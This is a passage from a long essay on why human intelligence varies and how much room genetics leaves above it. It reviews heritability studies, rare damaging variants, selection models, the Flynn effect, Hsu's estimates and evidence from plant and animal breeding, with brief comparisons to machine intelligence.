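Some drawbacks arise within thinking itself. If a forager picks 45 per cent of a bush's remaining berries each minute and the next bush is five minutes' walk away, the forager collects the most per hour by leaving each bush after about three minutes. Leaving after one minute reduces the hourly harvest by more than a quarter, and staying for ten reduces it by more than a third. Concentration involves the same trade-off whenever the returns to a task diminish and there is something else worth doing, so a person who could never be distracted would stay on such tasks too long.

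Drugs that increase concentration fit this pattern. In one trial, the stimulant modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamine helped people who did badly at a word-association task but made those who did well worse. These results suggest that many people are already near the best level of focus for these tasks, though drugs are crude interventions and may fail for reasons unrelated to evolution.

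Improving one ability can also damage another. The Russian mnemonist Solomon Shereshevsky had a memory so detailed that the psychologist Alexander Luria could find no limit to it. Shereshevsky complained that he had trouble recognising faces because he noticed how much they changed from one expression to the next. People with savant skills may be exceptionally good at calculation or drawing, but they are often poor at most other things.

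These cases are unusual. If trade-offs between abilities caused most of the differences between ordinary people, scores on different mental tests would be negatively correlated, and they aren't. So trade-offs may help to explain where the human average lies, but they can't be the main reason why some people are above it and others below. Mutations that damage many abilities at once are a more plausible explanation.

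### Why evolution hasn't already made people smarter

In *Algernon's Law* (1996), Yudkowsky turned the idea of hidden drawbacks into a rule for anyone hoping to improve the brain: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The rule is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically enhanced intelligence doesn't last. If a simple mutation could make people much cleverer without drawbacks, it would probably have occurred already and spread. The essayist Gwern Branwen's *The Algernon Argument* (2010) extended this reasoning to drugs taken to improve thinking. If a drug works by changing the level of a chemical the body makes, one should ask why the body doesn't already make the better amount.

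Bostrom and Sandberg call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge, and they think it can be answered. An enhancement may be possible because conditions have changed, because people want something other than what selection favoured, or because evolution could not reach the improvement. Each answer also applies to machines, usually more strongly.

Food is the clearest example of how conditions have changed. Doubling the brain's energy use would take about 410 extra kilocalories a day, which might have starved a forager but which an office worker could get from a sandwich. Caesareans have also relaxed the limit on head size. The demands on the brain have changed too. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) suggests that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve people's ability at formal mathematics, because there was hardly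 any selection for it, and that this might be worth having even at the expense of smell or navigation.

A machine avoids most of the biological drawbacks of higher intelligence, such as greater food needs and harder childbirth. Training is its equivalent of a slow childhood and may take months, but developers can copy the trained system as often as they like, whereas every child has to learn to read from scratch. However, larger models are more expensive to run and often slower to answer, which is why companies sell small models alongside their largest ones. A medium-sized system may be best for a given job, just as a medium-sized brain may have been best for a forager, but a customer with a harder problem can pay for a larger system.

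The difference in goals matters because selection favours only what increases the number of surviving children. Suppose a brain divides 100 units of cortex between two abilities, and performance at each is the square root of the units it gets. An even split gives the highest total, 7.1 on each. Moving ten units raises one score by 0.7 and lowers the other by slightly more, so selection for the total would act against the change. Someone who cared only about the first ability could give it all 100 units and score 10, which is 41 per cent more, without any better cortex. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky hoped to create human "Specialists" in much this way, and accepted that they would have blind spots.

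Sacrificing a person's other abilities and drives to improve one skill would be reckless, but developers routinely build machines that have only what their task requires. A chess program needs no sense of balance or drive to reproduce. This is one reason why machines may surpass the best humans at some tasks while remaining poor at others. However, Bostrom and Sandberg argue that anyone who explains the absence of an improvement by a difference between what selection favours and what people value should be able to name the disadvantage that made selection reject it. Otherwise, the disadvantage may be one that they would mind too.

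Evolution also can't build everything that would be useful. Bostrom and Sandberg mention diamond tooth enamel and silicon chips to help neurons compute, neither of which cells can make. *What is Algernon's Law?*, a critique of the idea, adds iodised salt, a cheap improvement to public health that no mutation could have supplied. Even a possible improvement may be out of reach if every small step towards it is harmful. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the appendix, which people might be better off without, but which selection can't easily eliminate because a smaller one becomes inflamed more often. Evolution is also slow. In the earlier example, even a variant with a 1 per cent advantage takes some 25,000 years to spread.

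Engineers face fewer of these restrictions. They can use silicon, borrow a component from an unrelated design and change many interdependent parts at once. Training adjusts a neural network in small steps, much as selection adjusts a species, but developers can redesign the network between training runs. Engineers can still find improvements difficult, for instance when chips and software have been developed together for so long that improving either would mean redesigning both, but they can at least recognise the better design and decide to pay for it.

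If costs such as food and childbirth kept human intelligence at its current level, there is no evolutionary reason to expect machine intelligence to stop there. This doesn't show how quickly machines will pass that level. Bostrom and Sandberg similarly say that a good explanation of why evolution didn't produce a human enhancement removes one reason to expect the enhancement to fail, but that it may still not work.

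## What genetic studies show about the sources of variation

The theories described so far predict different patterns in DNA. If harmful mutations cause most of the inherited differences in intelligence, the variants responsible should be mostly rare and mostly lower ability. If selection against both extremes matters more, about as many variants should raise ability as lower it. Geneticists can now test these predictions because biobanks hold DNA and test scores for hundreds of thousands of people. They still disagree, however, about how much of the variation in intelligence is inherited.

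### Heritability from twins and from measured DNA

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. If both kinds of twin have equally similar upbringings, the extra similarity of identical twins must come from their genes. Identical twins' IQs correlate at about 0.85 and fraternal twins' at about 0.6. Sharing the other half of the varying DNA therefore raises the correlation by about 0.25, so all of it should account for about 0.5 of the variance. Many studies give higher figures, especially for adults. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of about 0.6 to 0.8 for estimates from twins and siblings.

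Comparing identical and fraternal twins can overestimate how much genes contribute to variation in intelligence. Parents and teachers may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. Identical twins also share every combination of genetic variants, which fraternal twins seldom do, so if some pairs of variants matter only together, the calculation counts their effect one and a half times. Assortative mating, the tendency of people to choose partners like themselves, lowers the estimate because it makes fraternal twins more genetically alike than the method assumes.

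Estimates from measured DNA are lower. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests millions of variants, one at a time, to see whether people with more copies of a variant score higher. Statisticians can also estimate how much of the variance all the common variants explain together, including those with effects too weak to detect individually. A 2018 study by Savage and colleagues was the largest GWAS of intelligence for eight years. It covered 269,867 people and found 205 regions of the genome associated with test scores. Common variants together explained 19 per cent of the variance.

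van den Berg and colleagues nearly doubled the sample. Most of their data came from UK Biobank, a study of half a million British adults, in which 62 per cent of participants had taken a short reasoning test of 13 or 14 questions. For the rest, they predicted a score from 82 other variables. The predictions correlated at only 0.46 with real scores, but with data from other cohorts they brought the total to 490,700 people and raised the number of independent associations from 390 to 620. Common variants explained 23 per cent of the variance in a single sitting of the test, and 16 per cent after the team added the noisier predicted scores.

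These percentages are low partly because the test is unreliable. People who take it twice get scores that correlate at about 0.6, compared with about 0.9 for a full IQ test. If the changes between sittings are random error, only 60 per cent of the variance in scores reflects stable differences between people, and common variants explain 38 per cent of that (0.23/0.6). Some of the changes may be real, which would make 38 per cent too high. The test also correlates at only about 0.55 with g as measured by a thorough set of tests, so the corrected figure applies to what the short test consistently measures, which isn't quite g.

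### Separating a person's genes from their family's

A variant's estimated effect in a GWAS can include more than the variant's effect on a person's own biology. Parents who pass on a variant also provide the home, and the same variant may have influenced how much they read to their children. Because of assortative mating, someone who inherits a helpful variant from one parent tends to inherit other helpful variants from the other parent, so the first variant's estimated effect includes some of theirs. People from one district also share both ancestry and schools. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, found that local geography within Britain significantly inflated heritability estimates for reasoning scores and education until they corrected for birthplace. Their heritability estimate for education from one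 standard method also fell from 0.46 to 0.35 after they allowed for assortative mating.

Family-based studies avoid most of these problems because each parent passes on one of their two copies of each gene at random. Two siblings have the same parents and ancestry even if only one inherits a variant, so an average difference in scores across many such pairs must come from the variant or from DNA very close to it.

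Researchers with DNA from both parents and a child can also use the copies of genetic variants that the parents didn't pass on. The child doesn't carry these copies, so any link between them and the child's score must come from the home, ancestry or the parents' choice of partner. For example, if each copy of a variant that a child inherits predicts an extra 0.5 IQ points, and each copy that isn't passed on predicts an extra 0.2, the child's own DNA accounts for the remaining 0.3.

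With 4,749 such trios, van den Berg and colleagues estimated that people's own common variants explain 21 per cent of the variance in scores from a single test sitting, close to the 23 per cent from the ordinary GWAS. The standard error was 9 percentage points, so this result is weak evidence on its own, but they cite a larger family-based study that found 19 per cent with a standard error of under 3. Family background doesn't seem to inflate the common-variant estimate much for this kind of test.

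The blog post *Is missing heritability actually missing?* puts the family-based estimates at 11 to 17 per cent and concludes that the heritability of IQ is probably 15 to 25 per cent, which would mean that twin studies greatly exaggerate it. This comparison makes the gap look too large, because the family-based figures count only common variants and often come from short tests. If the 19 per cent came from tests with a reliability of 0.6, it would correspond to 32 per cent of the stable differences. If rarer variants then added another third, the total would be about 42 per cent. That is still lower than most twin estimates, but not by a factor of three or four.

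### Counting the rarer variants

*Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence* was an early attempt to measure genetic effects that common variants don't capture. It analysed the scores of about 20,000 Scots on four cognitive tests, and most of them had relatives in the study. Relatives inherit long stretches of DNA from the same ancestors, so they share the rare variants in those stretches even if nobody has measured them. Common variants explained 23 per cent of the variance in g, and the additional DNA that relatives share explained another 31 per cent, for a total of 54 per cent.

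Relatives may also share schools and habits, so the researchers repeated the analysis with 7,019 unrelated people, inferring their rarer variants from a reference panel. Together, the variants explained 50 per cent of the variance in intelligence. Those with frequencies between 0.1 and 1 per cent explained 23 per cent, nearly as much as all the more common ones. The researchers took this as support for mutation-selection balance, but the standard error on the 23 per cent was almost 10 points, so the true figure could easily be as low as 5 per cent or as high as 40.

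Wainschtein and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by using whole-genome sequences from 347,630 unrelated people in UK Biobank. They analysed 40 million variants with frequencies down to one in 10,000. On average across 34 traits, these variants accounted for 88 per cent of the heritability that the team estimated from relatives in the same biobank. Variants with a frequency of at least 1 per cent contributed 68 percentage points of this, and rarer ones contributed the other 20.

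Measured DNA explained 33 per cent of the variance in scores on the reasoning test, compared with an estimate of 41 per cent from relatives. The gap is small enough to be due to chance. If the test's reliability is 0.6, these figures correspond to 55 and 68 per cent of the stable differences between people, close to the twin estimates.

| Source | People | What it counts | Share of variance in scores |
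|---|---|---|---|
| Savage and colleagues | 269,867 | Common variants | 19% |
| *Genomic analysis of family data* | 19,036, many related | Common variants and other DNA that relatives share | 54% |
| *Genomic analysis of family data* | 7,019 unrelated | Variants down to 0.1% frequency | 50% |
| Wainschtein and colleagues | Up to 347,630 | Variants down to 0.01% frequency | 33% |
| van den Berg and colleagues | 490,700 | Common variants, including predicted scores | 16% |
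| van den Berg and colleagues | 4,749 trios | The child's own common variants | 21% |

The whole-genome study hasn't ended the dispute over twin studies. According to *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, partisans on both sides agree that the study settles the question of missing heritability but disagree about the answer. Defenders of twin studies can point out that most of the missing heritability has been found. Critics can reply that comparisons of unrelated people still mix in the effects of parents and partner choice. Rare variants make this problem worse because they tend to be concentrated in particular places and families. They accounted for 43 per cent of the heritability of education, the largest share for any trait in the study, and education is the trait most obviously affected by family background.

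For reasoning scores, rare variants accounted for 8 of the 33 percentage points, or about 25 per cent. They therefore contribute to the variation, but much less than the Scottish study suggested.

### Genes that lower ability when damaged

The rarest variants are the best place to look for mutation load. In *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) studied the protein-coding DNA of 454,787 people in UK Biobank. They counted variants carried by only a few people and compared those that cut a protein short, those that change one of its building blocks, and "synonymous" ones that leave the protein unchanged.

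People with more protein-shortening variants had lower reasoning scores, slower reactions and less schooling, and variants that changed a protein's building blocks had similar effects. Synonymous variants, which leave the building blocks unchanged, made no difference to reasoning or reaction time, as expected if damage to proteins is the cause. They had a small positive association with schooling, a sign that some social or geographical bias remained in the education results. An earlier study had found no association between rare variants and ability, but its sample was far smaller.

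Chen and colleagues also identified eight individual genes that lowered performance when damaged. The clearest case was *KDM5B*, which helps control the activity of other genes. About one person in 1,900 carried a variant that shortens its protein. Carriers scored 0.55 standard deviations lower on the reasoning test, or about eight IQ points, and had a year and a half less schooling. By contrast, a typical common variant linked to schooling changes its length by a week or two. Mice with one damaged copy of the gene did worse than normal mice in a maze, and mice with two damaged copies did worse still.

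After adding the predicted scores, van den Berg and colleagues found 26 such genes. Damage to any of them lowered scores, by the equivalent of 5 to 16 IQ points for the genes where they could estimate an average effect. Fourteen were already known to cause developmental disorders. The associations hardly changed when they left out people with recorded diagnoses, so some adults who seem healthy score lower because of a single damaged gene.

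These effects are large for carriers but explain little of the variation in the population. Only about one person in 200 carried damage to any of the 26 genes. If the average effect is half a standard deviation, all 26 together account for roughly 0.1 per cent of the variance. Chen and colleagues studied a wider set of genes, recording whether people had any damaging variant in those that selection protects most strongly. This explained about 0.2 per cent of the variance in schooling, compared with 1.3 per cent for a score built from common variants. Their measure is crude because it treats one damaging variant the same as several, but a better one would have to explain many times more variance to show that these variants contribute much to differences across the population.

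Most damaged genes seem to make little difference to intelligence. *Exome sequencing and analysis of 454,787 UK Biobank participants* reports that people carry a median of 214 variants likely to disable a gene. If each lowered IQ by even one point, everyone would be severely intellectually disabled.

Rare variants matter more at the bottom of the range than in the middle. *KDM5B* carriers average eight points below everyone else, which would make them about three times as likely to score below 70 and a quarter as likely to score above 130. *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits* (Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that common variants alone don't adequately describe one or both extremes of 74 traits. So the causes of very low ability may differ from the causes of ordinary differences. Nobody has found rare variants that raise intelligence by a comparable amount,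 which fits the impression that the ablest people have unusually many small advantages rather than a special gene.

### Inbreeding and fathers' age

The load theory also predicts that harmful variants do extra damage when inherited from both parents, which is more likely when the parents are related. In *Directional dominance on stature and cognition in diverse human populations*, Joshi and colleagues (2015) measured how much of each person's DNA was identical in both copies, using 354,224 people from 102 cohorts. People with more identical DNA were shorter and had lower general cognitive ability and less schooling. For a child of first cousins, the effect was equivalent to ten months less schooling.

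Social differences between families are an unlikely explanation, because the effects of having related parents were similar on different continents, even though cousin marriage is more common among the poor in some countries and among the rich in others. Blood pressure and cholesterol showed no such effect. These results are good evidence that variants which lower ability tend to do extra harm when inherited from both parents, as expected if selection has long favoured higher ability or something closely linked to it. They are weak evidence of how much of the variance these variants explain, because most people's parents are not closely related.

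Fathers' age is a weaker test, because the new mutations passed on by a father twenty years older are expected to change a child's IQ by less than half a point. In *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality*, older fathers at first appeared to have slightly more intelligent children. After adjustment for the parents' IQs, the association became slightly negative, but small enough to be due to chance.

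*Paternal Age at Childbearing and Offspring Psychiatric and Academic Morbidity* (D'Onofrio et al., 2014) compared siblings in a sample of 2.6 million Swedes. The odds of low educational attainment were 1.7 times as high for children born when their father was at least 45 as for siblings born when he was in his early twenties. This difference is far too large to be explained by new mutations alone, since losing half an IQ point would raise the odds of being in the bottom fifth by a factor of only about 1.06. Comparing siblings controls for whatever stays the same in a family, but by 45 a father may also have less energy, more children or a new partner.

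### Have common variants refuted the load theory?

Differences in IQ, like differences in height, come mostly from common genetic variants with tiny effects. In discussions of AI takeoff, people sometimes say this finding refutes the load theory. It does show that the simple picture, in which a few dozen seriously harmful mutations separate one person from another, is wrong. In the earlier worked example, selection of 1 per cent against each copy of a harmful variant kept its frequency at about one in a thousand, and variants that rare explain only a minority of the differences in intelligence.

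But a common variant can still be slightly harmful, because drift can outweigh weak selection. A reasonable estimate of the long-term effective size of the human population is 15,000. At that size, drift outweighs selection when a variant reduces the number of surviving children by less than about one part in 30,000. A reduction of one part in 10,000 is only three times that threshold, so a variant with that effect can still become quite common.

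Simons, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025), in *Simple scaling laws control the genetic architectures of human complex traits*, worked out what this implies for the variance. Their model treats each person as a point in a space with many dimensions, one for each trait, and people have fewer children the further they are from the best point. A variant shifts its carriers by *b*₁ on the first trait, *b*₂ on the second, and so on. The strength of selection against it is

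*s* = (*b*₁² + *b*₂² + … + *bₙ*²) / *Vs*,

where *Vs* again describes how wide the range of acceptable values is. The terms for other traits allow for the "apparent" stabilising selection described earlier.

Variants under stronger selection tend to have larger effects on any given trait, and their average squared effect, *b*², rises in proportion to the strength of selection, *s*. A variant with frequency *q* adds 2*b*²*q*(1 − *q*) to the trait's variance. When selection is weak, doubling *s* doubles *b*² and hardly changes *q*, so the contribution nearly doubles. When selection is strong, *q* falls as fast as *b*² rises, as in the house-of-cards model, so the contribution stops growing.

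Damage to the gene *KDM5B* illustrates this ceiling. It lowers IQ by about eight points, but only one person in 1,900 has it, so it accounts for about 0.016 per cent of the variance. A common variant with a frequency of one half that adds 0.3 points per copy accounts for 0.02 per cent. The common variant would rank slightly higher in a GWAS, although damage to *KDM5B* has an effect 27 times as large.

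O'Connor and colleagues (2019) called this "flattening" in *Extreme Polygenicity of Complex Traits Is Explained by Negative Selection*. Across 33 traits, they found heritability spread about four times more evenly among common variants than among less common ones. They concluded that without selection, far fewer variants would account for most of the differences between people. The thousands of tiny effects in GWAS results could therefore be what remains after selection removed most of the large ones.

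Simons and colleagues' model fit 95 traits well. *Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints* (Zhu, Simons and colleagues, 2026) extended it to psychiatric disorders and other traits that depend mainly on the brain, including scores on the UK Biobank reasoning test. The paper reports that mutations at unusually many places in the genome affect these traits, as Keller and Miller had proposed, and that selection acts more strongly against these variants than against those affecting other traits.

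GWAS discoveries are a biased sample of the variants that matter, because the chance of detecting a variant depends on 2*q*(1 − *q*)*b*², where *q* is its frequency and *b* is its effect size. When effects are very small, only variants with a frequency near one half are detectable. The variants that GWAS detect for brain-related traits are more common than those detected for other traits, but this doesn't show that the variants affecting brain-related traits are more common overall.

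Detection bias can't explain everything, since the whole-genome estimates include undetected variants and still attribute most of the heritability to common ones. But the model also predicts that common variants would predominate, even if selection acted against all of them. *Is missing heritability actually missing?* calculates from the fitted strengths of selection that variants with frequencies below 0.5 per cent should supply 9 to 25 per cent of heritability, with brain-related traits at the low end. Wainschtein and colleagues found that variants with frequencies below 1 per cent supply about 22 per cent on average.

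Rarer variants tend to have larger effects, which is more direct evidence of selection. *Widespread signatures of natural selection across human complex traits* measures this relationship with an exponent that would be zero if effect size and frequency were unrelated, and finds a value of about −0.6 for most traits. At that value, a variant with a frequency of 1 per cent typically has 2.6 times the effect of one with a frequency of 50 per cent. *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation*, a review of the theory, concludes that such patterns rule out models in which traits have nothing to do with survival or reproduction.

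This supports only part of the load theory. Mutation appears to supply the variants and selection appears to remove them, but in the model that fits best, a variant under selection is equally likely to raise or lower the trait. If that holds for intelligence, common variants don't show that ordinary people fall far short of a mutation-free ideal. The evidence that mutations mostly lower ability comes from badly damaged genes and inbreeding, and it may not apply to variants that change IQ by a fraction of a point. The model also assumes that each trait's average has settled near its best value, so recent selection for higher or lower intelligence would change the estimates.

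### Schooling, illness and rising test scores

Genetic differences within a population don't limit how much a change in the environment can affect everyone. During the twentieth century, raw scores on intelligence tests rose so much that test makers had to keep recalibrating the tests. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from nearly four million people in 31 countries and found an average gain of 2.8 IQ points per decade between 1909 and 2013, or almost two standard deviations in all.

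Genetic change can't be the cause of the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores across generations. With a heritability of 0.5, selection could have produced a rise this large only if the people who became parents in each generation had scored, on average, about 16 points above their generation's mean. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) confirmed in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* that the cause was not genetic, using data from Norway, where scores rose for decades and then began to fall. Both trends appeared among brothers, who have the same parents.

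Average scores can rise like this even when heritability is high. If better schooling gives everyone five more points, people's ranks, the variance and heritability all stay the same. It is less clear what the gains represent. They were largest on abstract puzzles and smallest on tests of acquired knowledge, so people may have become more practised at a certain kind of thinking without becoming better at learning in general.

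Schooling is probably one of the causes of variation in intelligence. When Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, municipalities made the change at different times. In *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, Brinch and Galloway (2012) used these differences in timing to estimate a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* and estimated a gain of one to five points a year.

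If schooling in a population varies with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, and each year adds two IQ points, schooling produces a standard deviation of five points, which is 11 per cent of the variance in IQ. Part of this overlaps with the genetic share. A child whose genes make lessons easier or more enjoyable will tend to stay at school longer and gain more from it, and a twin study would count that gain as genetic.

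Illness and poor nutrition can also do serious harm. Severe iodine deficiency during pregnancy and infancy lowers a child's IQ by about ten points. Where nearly everyone gets enough iodine, deficiency contributes almost nothing to the variance in IQ. Heritability estimates from prosperous volunteers don't measure how much such problems matter elsewhere.

### How much of the variance each explanation covers

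The table gives rough shares of the variation in scores on a full IQ test among adults in a rich country. The ranges allow for test error and disagreement between methods.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Main reason for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Variants with frequencies of 1% or more | 25–40% | Family-based studies give lower figures than studies of unrelated people |
| Variants between 0.01% and 1% | 5–15% | Geography and family background are hardest to remove for rare variants |
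| Still rarer variants | 0–5% | Estimates are unreliable at such low frequencies |
| Genetic effects that appear only in studies of twins or relatives | 0–25% | They may be combinations of variants or errors of the method |
| Schooling, upbringing and illness | 10–40% | Much of this overlaps with genetic effects |
| Test error and accidents of development | 10–15% | Reliability differs between tests |

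Mutation load in the strict sense, meaning rare variants that lower ability, accounts for at most the second and third rows, probably between 5% and 20% of the variance. The true figure may be near the bottom of this range, because some rare variants presumably raise ability. Most of the rest of the measured genetic variance comes from common variants, which mutation, weak selection and drift together seem able to explain. Nobody yet knows how much of that selection acted on intelligence itself and how much on other effects of the same variants. Helpful variants that are still spreading, and trade-offs between abilities, may also contribute, but nobody has measured how much. Nearly all the DNA evidence comes from people of European ancestry, and much of it from a single short test in one British biobank.

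## Whether human biology leaves room for much higher intelligence

When thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, the helpful and harmful ones a person inherits mostly cancel out, so few people are far above average. For the same reason, the most intelligent people may be far below the highest intelligence that human genes could produce.

### How chance keeps people near the average

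Suppose that *N* independent variants affect intelligence, that the helpful version of each has a frequency of one half, and that each copy of it adds *a* points. Everyone has 2*N* copies in all, and on average half of them are helpful. The best possible genotype has *N* more helpful copies than that, so it is *Na* points above the mean. Each variant contributes *a*²/2 to the variance, which makes the genetic standard deviation *a*√(*N*/2). In SDs, the best genotype is therefore

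*Na* / (*a*√(*N*/2)) = √(2*N*)

above the mean. With 10,000 variants, that is 141 SDs. If genetic differences account for half the variance in IQ, one genetic SD is 10.6 points, and the best genotype is 1,500 points above average.

Nobody comes close to inheriting all 20,000 helpful copies, because chance rarely departs far from an even split. The probability of inheriting them all is one in 10⁶⁰²⁰. In this example the average person has 10,000 helpful copies, and the SD is only 71. Among eight billion people, the highest genetic score should be a little over six SDs above the mean, or about 10,450 copies, which is 52 per cent of the total. Including all of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would raise the expected maximum only to about 6.7 SDs.

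Too few people have ever lived for us to expect anyone ten or twenty standard deviations above the mean, even if human brains could work that well. The highest scores on record reflect how many people there have been, not a biological limit.

The size of the room above us depends on how common the helpful versions already are. If their frequency is *p*, the best genotype is √(2*N*(1 − *p*)/*p*) SDs above the mean. For 10,000 variants this gives:

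| Frequency of the helpful versions | Best genotype, in genetic SDs above the mean | In IQ points above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 283 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 141 | 1,500 |
| 80% | 71 | 750 |
| 90% | 47 | 500 |
| 99% | 14 | 150 |

The formula also assumes that all variants have equal effects. If a few have much larger effects than the rest, there is less room. If the effects follow an exponential distribution, for example, the room shrinks from 141 SDs to 100.

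### Hsu's estimate

Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, made the best-known calculation of this kind. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), he argued that existing human genetic variants could combine to produce people as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond a normal person.

To estimate the number of variants, Hsu's group compared several thousand people in pairs and checked whether those who differed more in ability also differed at more places in their DNA. Pairs differed at about 40 more places for each SD of difference in ability. If *N* harmful variants each have frequency *p*, one SD corresponds to roughly √(*pN*) of them, so a *p* of 0.1 to 0.2 gives an *N* of 8,000 to 16,000. But any two people differed at about 261,000 places, give or take 1,500, and even after averaging over many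 pairs the noise was 50 to 100 places, more than the signal. Hsu concluded that the true number was probably not much larger than 10,000.

He then took the square root of 10,000 and put the best genotype about 100 SDs above average. In the magazine Nautilus, he translated this into more than 1,000 IQ points. For simplicity, his square-root calculation left out how common the variants are, and his own frequencies give a smaller answer. In his worked example, the average person carries 1,000 harmful variants, and someone three SDs above average carries 900. At that rate, removing all 1,000 would add 30 SDs, which is still five times the six SDs he suggests for von Neumann.

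Hsu assumed that the rarer version of a variant usually lowers ability. If rarer versions raise ability as often as they lower it, as in the model of selection that best fits the genetic data, the best genotype would be much further above the mean. With 10,000 variants whose rarer version has a frequency of 10 per cent, it would be 236 SDs above. The estimate therefore ranges from tens of SDs to hundreds, depending on facts about the variants that nobody has yet established.

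Ordinary reproduction can reach very little of this room, because siblings differ genetically less than strangers do. If heritability is 0.5, the genetic SD among siblings is about 7.5 IQ points. Even if parents could predict intelligence perfectly from DNA, the best of ten embryos would on average be only 11.5 points above the mean of all ten. Hsu gave a higher estimate in Nautilus, where he wrote that parents who chose among ten or so embryos could raise their child's IQ by 15 points or more.

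### Whether the effects would keep adding up

Hsu's sum assumes additivity, meaning that each variant has the same effect whatever other variants a person has. This assumption works well within the normal range. Breeders use additive models to predict the milk yield of cattle, and the IQs of relatives are similar roughly in proportion to the DNA they share.

Variation can look additive even when genes interact strongly, though, as Hsu explains. If two variants each have a frequency of 10 per cent, only 1 per cent of chromosome sets carry both, so an effect that depends on the combination contributes little to the differences between people. In *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, Hill (2010) cautiously concludes that additive variance doesn't prove additive effects. Someone with 1,000 rare variants has nearly 500,000 pairs of them. Interactions could therefore matter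 greatly to how a brain works yet barely show up in comparisons between people, and they might change each variant's effect in a genotype unlike any that exists.

Diminishing returns would be equally hard to detect. Suppose ability rises with the number of helpful variants but gradually levels off at 20 SDs above the present average. Someone whose variants add up to 2 SDs would be at 1.9, a shortfall of 1.5 IQ points, while someone whose variants add up to 100 SDs would be at 19.9. In data from ordinary people, this curve would look almost the same as a straight line. Test makers also scale IQ scores to fit a bell curve, which could remove even that small bend.

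The same calculation gives an absurd answer for height, which is also highly polygenic. In a May 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, the Harvard geneticist David Reich said that a person with the taller version of every variant would be as tall as a tall building, which will never happen. If one SD is 7 centimetres, 100 SDs would add 7 metres, making a person nearly 9 metres tall. At five times normal height and the same proportions, the body would weigh 125 times as much, but the leg bones would have only 25 times the cross-section. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for a brain, because nobody knows which part would fail first.

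Side effects add up as well. Suppose the variants that raise intelligence also tend to raise blood pressure, with a genetic correlation of only 0.1. That correlation would matter little among ordinary people, but a genotype with every intelligence-raising variant would raise blood pressure by 0.1 × √(2*N*), or 14 genetic SDs when *N* is 10,000, which would surely be fatal. If the correlation were zero, the typical shift would be only about 1.4 SDs. Anyone designing such a genotype would have to leave out many intelligence-raising variants to protect the rest of the body, so the achievable increase in intelligence must be smaller than the formula suggests.

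The blog post *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (Freethought Blogs, 2016) mocks Hsu for predicting IQs of about 1,000 without knowing what the number means. The complaint about the number is fair, because IQ scores are based on rank in a population. An IQ of 1,000 is 60 SDs above the mean, and on a bell curve only about one person in 10⁷⁸⁴ would score that high. Hsu had already conceded in Nautilus that IQ scores may have no meaning in this range. His underlying claim is that such a person would be far more capable than anyone who has lived, which could be true even if no test could measure the difference. That claim depends on additivity holding well beyond six SDs, though perhaps not as far as 100.

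### What breeders have achieved

Hsu's best evidence comes from plant and animal breeding, which has pushed traits far beyond their original range. The longest experiment began in 1896, when C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois started selecting maize for the amount of oil and protein in its kernels. All the lines came from one variety, Burr's White. In each generation the breeders analysed individual ears and grew the next crop from about the best fifth, most recently 12 out of 60.

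*From Means to QTL* (Dudley 2007) traces the results of selecting maize for high and low oil content over 106 generations. The original maize contained about 4.7 per cent oil. After 61 generations the high-oil and low-oil lines differed by 34 of the original standard deviations (SDs), and both were outside the range of any unselected maize. By generation 100 the high-oil line averaged 22.4 per cent in field trials, about 43 original SDs above the starting point. If the breeders had instead searched 6,000 ears of the original variety, about as many as they would test in 100 generations, the best would probably have been less than four SDs above average. Selection went much further because each generation could build on the lucky combinations of genes in the one before.

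Protein responded in the same way. According to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*, protein content started at 8 to 12 per cent, then rose to 32 per cent in the high line and fell to 4 per cent in the low line.

The low lines eventually stopped responding to selection, in one case because almost no oil was left to remove. The high lines were still improving after a century, and Dudley reports no significant loss of genetic variance in them between generations 69 and 98. When breeders reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations, the lines moved back, so they still had useful variation. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil, and that none accounted for more than 2 per cent of it.

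The maize results may still overstate the room for higher intelligence. Dudley estimates that the gene variants that raise oil had a frequency of only about 20 per cent in the original crop. By the formula above, this gives twice as much room as a frequency of 50 per cent and four times as much as 80 per cent. If selection favoured intelligence for much of human history, many helpful variants may already be common. Hill notes that traits closely tied to survival and reproduction usually respond faster to downward selection than to upward selection, as one would expect if natural selection had already raised them. Some of the gain in maize also came from sources other than the original variants. New mutations probably contributed, and nitrogen fertiliser, introduced in generation 53, nearly doubled the rate at which protein rose.

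Broilers, chickens bred for meat, have changed almost as much. Researchers raised a preserved 1957 strain alongside modern birds, on both old and new diets, to separate the effects of breeding from those of better feed. Hill reports that at eight weeks the 1957 birds weighed 0.81 kilograms and the 2001 birds 3.95, nearly five times as much, and that at least 80 per cent of the difference was genetic. Breast meat rose from 11 to 21 per cent.

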